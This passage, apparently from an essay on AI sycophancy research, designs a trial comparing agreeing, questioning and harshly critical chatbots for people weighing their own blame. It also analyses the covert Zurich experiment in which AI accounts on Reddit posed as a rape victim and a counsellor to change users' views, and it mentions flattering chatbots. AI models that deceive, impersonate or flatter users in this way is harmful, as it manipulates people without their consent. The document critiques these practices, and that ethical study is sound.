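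Some people will take neutral replies as approval. To measure how often this happens, the researchers should ask all participants what they thought the chatbot believed about their conduct.

The four chatbots should be equally warm, or researchers could mistake the effect of warmth for the effect of questions. Isley and colleagues asked 200 people to compare replies that told Reddit users they were in the wrong with more receptive versions of the same replies. People rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the user would be more likely to listen to them. But the raters were bystanders, not the people being told that they had behaved badly.

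The plain-verdict chatbot would also have to give its actual assessment of each case. Unlike the disapproving AI in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, it would clear people when the facts supported doing so.

Where it is safe and both people agree, the researchers should ask the other person for their account. *ASIDE* offers a partial model. It has each partner in a couple separately edit an AI's guesses about what the other was thinking during an argument by text message, then presents the argument and the edited guesses as an animated scene. In Robin's case, the researchers would contact Sam only with Robin's permission, ask for Sam's consent, and pass nothing from one to the other. Hearing from researchers might prompt Sam to bring the matter up, so they should wait until they have taken Robin's final measurements. People who allow this contact will probably have milder conflicts than people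 who refuse, so the researchers would need to report results for the two groups separately.

A week and a month after the chat, the researchers would ask participants what they had done. The questions should be specific, such as "Have you told your manager about the missed check?", because people can more easily give themselves too much credit when asked "Have you made amends?" Independent readers would decide in advance what, if anything, each participant still had to put right, so that an apology from someone who owed none would not count as a success.

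The trial should measure distress before the chat, straight after it and a month later. If questions help most people see their conduct accurately but leave a few unable to sleep, average distress could hide the harm to those few. Researchers should pay particular attention to people who were not at fault.

Finally, the researchers would explain exactly how the chatbot had tried to influence people and ask whether they were glad of it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers told participants about a chatbot's hidden incentive and asked how far they agreed that it was morally wrong. Robin's answer would be useful but not decisive, because people may be glad of flattery, and someone who has just had an embarrassing talk with their manager may resent a fair question. But if many people objected to a style once they understood it, that would be a good reason not to use it, even if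 it improved their judgement.

### Scoring accuracy instead of guilt

The main outcome should be how accurately people see their own responsibility. Suppose a panel reads both sides' accounts and the emails from the day and puts Robin's share of the blame at 60 percent. If Robin says 30 percent before the chat, the error is the gap between the two figures, 30 points.

The table gives invented results for this Robin and for the one who did the check properly but got a time slightly wrong and can't stop worrying about it.

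| When Robin gives a figure | Robin who blamed Sam (panel says 60%) | Error | Robin who got a time wrong (panel says 5%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 30% | 30 points | 45% | 40 points |
| After agreement | 20% | 40 points | 15% | 10 points |
| After questions | 50% | 10 points | 20% | 15 points |
| After harsh criticism | 90% | 30 points | 80% | 75 points |

If a trial measured only guilt, harsh criticism would look best because it produces the highest figures in both cases. But it leaves the Robin who blamed Sam exactly as far from the panel's view as before, with too much blame instead of too little, and it leaves the Robin who got a time wrong much worse off. Questions do best across the two cases, with an average error of 12.5 points, compared with 25 for agreement and 52.5 for harsh criticism. Agreement does slightly better than questions for the Robin who got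 a time wrong, so researchers who recruited only guilty people would never discover that agreement sometimes helps.

A fair test compares Robin's answer after the chat with the answers of the no-conversation group, not with Robin's own answer before it. If people like the Robin who blamed Sam typically move from 30 to 40 percent overnight without a chatbot, their error would be 20 points. Harsh criticism left an error of 30 points, so it would have made Robin's view less accurate than no conversation at all.

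The researchers should ask about each act separately instead of asking for a single percentage, because the panel might hold Robin almost wholly responsible for misleading the manager but only partly responsible for the wrong total. Panel members will also disagree with each other. If their figures for Robin range from 40 to 80 percent, an answer of 50 percent shouldn't count as a mistake, and the researchers could count only how far an answer falls outside that range.

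The panel should include people from different backgrounds who don't know which group a participant was in or what figure the participant gave. The score still measures agreement with a careful panel, which is not quite the same as the truth. If the panel has only the participant's account, it may be too lenient with the participant for the same reasons a chatbot would.

### How many people the trial needs

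In Cheng and colleagues' live chats with 800 participants, willingness to repair differed by about half a point between people whose AI had agreed with them and people whose AI had disapproved. If agreement caused half of that gap, a comparison between the agreeing group and a no-conversation group would have to detect a difference of about a quarter of a point.

That depends on how much people's answers vary, as measured by the *standard deviation*. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.75 to −0.22, so it extended about 0.265 either side of the middle. Dividing 0.265 by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.135. With roughly 400 people in each group, the standard error equals the standard deviation times √(2/400), so the standard deviation must be about 1.9 points on the seven-point scale.

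Researchers usually want at least 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.9² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 900.

Six groups would therefore need about 5,400 people. If a quarter of them dropped out before the final questions, the researchers would need to start with about 7,200. Detecting the full half-point gap would take fewer than 250 people per group, because an effect twice as large takes about a quarter as many people to detect.

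A quarter of a point is only 0.13 standard deviations. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used simulations based on pilot data to plan a sample of 1,050 people, which would give 90 percent power to detect an effect about twice as large. Running such simulations would be sensible here too, because nobody yet knows how much accuracy scores vary.

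Some design choices would change the number of participants needed. Comparing each of the other five groups with the no-conversation group creates five chances of a false positive, and a strict correction for this would raise the number to about 1,350 per group. Asking people for their views both before and after the chat could roughly halve the number, if the two answers were closely related. But someone who typed "30 percent" before the chat may repeat it afterward to seem consistent, so the researchers might ask only a random half of participants beforehand.

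Testing whether a style works differently for people who were at fault and people who weren't would take about four times as many participants as testing for an overall effect of the same size. The trial may therefore give only a rough answer to that question.

### What to tell participants beforehand

If the researchers tell Robin they are testing whether a chatbot can make people accept blame, Robin may give the answers they seem to want, or resist. If they hide the purpose, they are deceiving Robin in a study about influencing people fairly.

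Disclosure can change the result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as an AI made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), but also showing people the chatbot's instructions reduced the shift to 6.3 points.

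This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which a warning about persuasion had no detectable effect. The results may differ because of what participants were told. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read that a campaign's chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim, which would make most people wary. A notice like "This chatbot will ask you about the other person" is much less alarming. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that they can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered.

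Researchers have several ways to handle the problem, and can combine them.

| Approach | What Robin learns, and when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The purpose and the chatbot's instructions, before the chat | Robin may answer to suit the purpose or resist it. |
| Advance consent to incomplete information | Before the chat, that the researchers are holding some details back | Robin can't fully judge what the study involves. |
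| Debriefing | The full explanation, straight after the chat | The explanation may change what Robin does next. |
| Delayed disclosure | The full explanation, weeks later | Robin may already have acted on a bad reply. |

The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* told participants that the researchers would not describe every detail at the start, to keep the results valid. Participants received a full debriefing at the end. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), nobody told participants, either before they consented or after the study, that the assistant had instructions to play down experts' risk estimates. The researchers considered the risk low because the city and its flood barriers were fictional. That reasoning wouldn't apply to Robin, whose manager and colleague are real.

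A good debriefing can undo some kinds of harm. In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, and participants' belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But it is easier to correct a false claim than to take back a judgement about someone's conduct. If Robin had already decided to say nothing, a debriefing a month later would not help Sam.

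The best compromise is probably to tell everyone the full range of possibilities. The consent form could say: "You may talk to one of several chatbots, or to none. Some may take your side more than the facts justify. Others may tell you that you were wrong. We will tell you which one you had, and why, within a month." Robin would then know that a chatbot might flatter, but not whether this one did. This general notice might not weaken the effects much, since explicit warnings about sycophancy did little to reduce an agreeing AI's influence in the earlier experiment on labels.

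People in the agreeing group should get their explanation the same evening, right after they rate their own conduct, along with an offer to talk to the question-led chatbot. The trial then could not measure how an evening of unchallenged agreement affects conduct over a month. That is a loss, but measuring this effect would mean leaving people like Sam without an explanation for a month, at the risk of harm. The other groups could wait a month for their explanation.

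The researchers could also tell a random half of the question-led group how their chatbot would work. If the style helped only when people didn't know about it, developers would have a strong reason not to use it, because the chatbot couldn't tell users what it was doing and still help them.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For some replies, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.

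The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they had found that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said they had checked every comment for harm.

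Those checks couldn't replace consent. People on r/ChangeMyView had asked for arguments, but they hadn't agreed to be research subjects, to have a model profile them, or to be told invented stories of abuse. Under most accounts of manipulation, changing someone's mind by posing as a rape victim is a clear case, because the person is responding to evidence that doesn't exist.

The comments could also harm forum members who didn't receive them. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Similarly, if a company secretly gave some users a harsher chatbot to see who apologized, every user who found out would have reason to wonder whether their own conversations had been part of the test.

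Ethics review didn't prevent this. The researchers' draft says that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, though its recommendations were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*). iAfrica reports that the instructions to the AI models falsely claimed that the Reddit users had given informed consent. The lead researcher received a formal warning, although the university's ethics commission maintained that the risks were minimal. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to consult online communities before experimenting on them, according to SWI swissinfo.ch.

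The deception also produced weaker evidence than it seemed to. The draft reports that 9 to 18 percent of the AI comments changed the poster's mind, compared with 3 percent of human ones. But the researchers randomized only the type of AI reply, so the comparison with people wasn't controlled. They also dropped more than half of the posts because they had since been deleted. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

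In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but still argue for experiments conducted openly. The forum's moderators likewise told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

Foote and colleagues had already run their trial on Reddit this way, with the moderators' help. They lost most of their potential participants by asking permission, but everyone who talked to the chatbot had chosen to.
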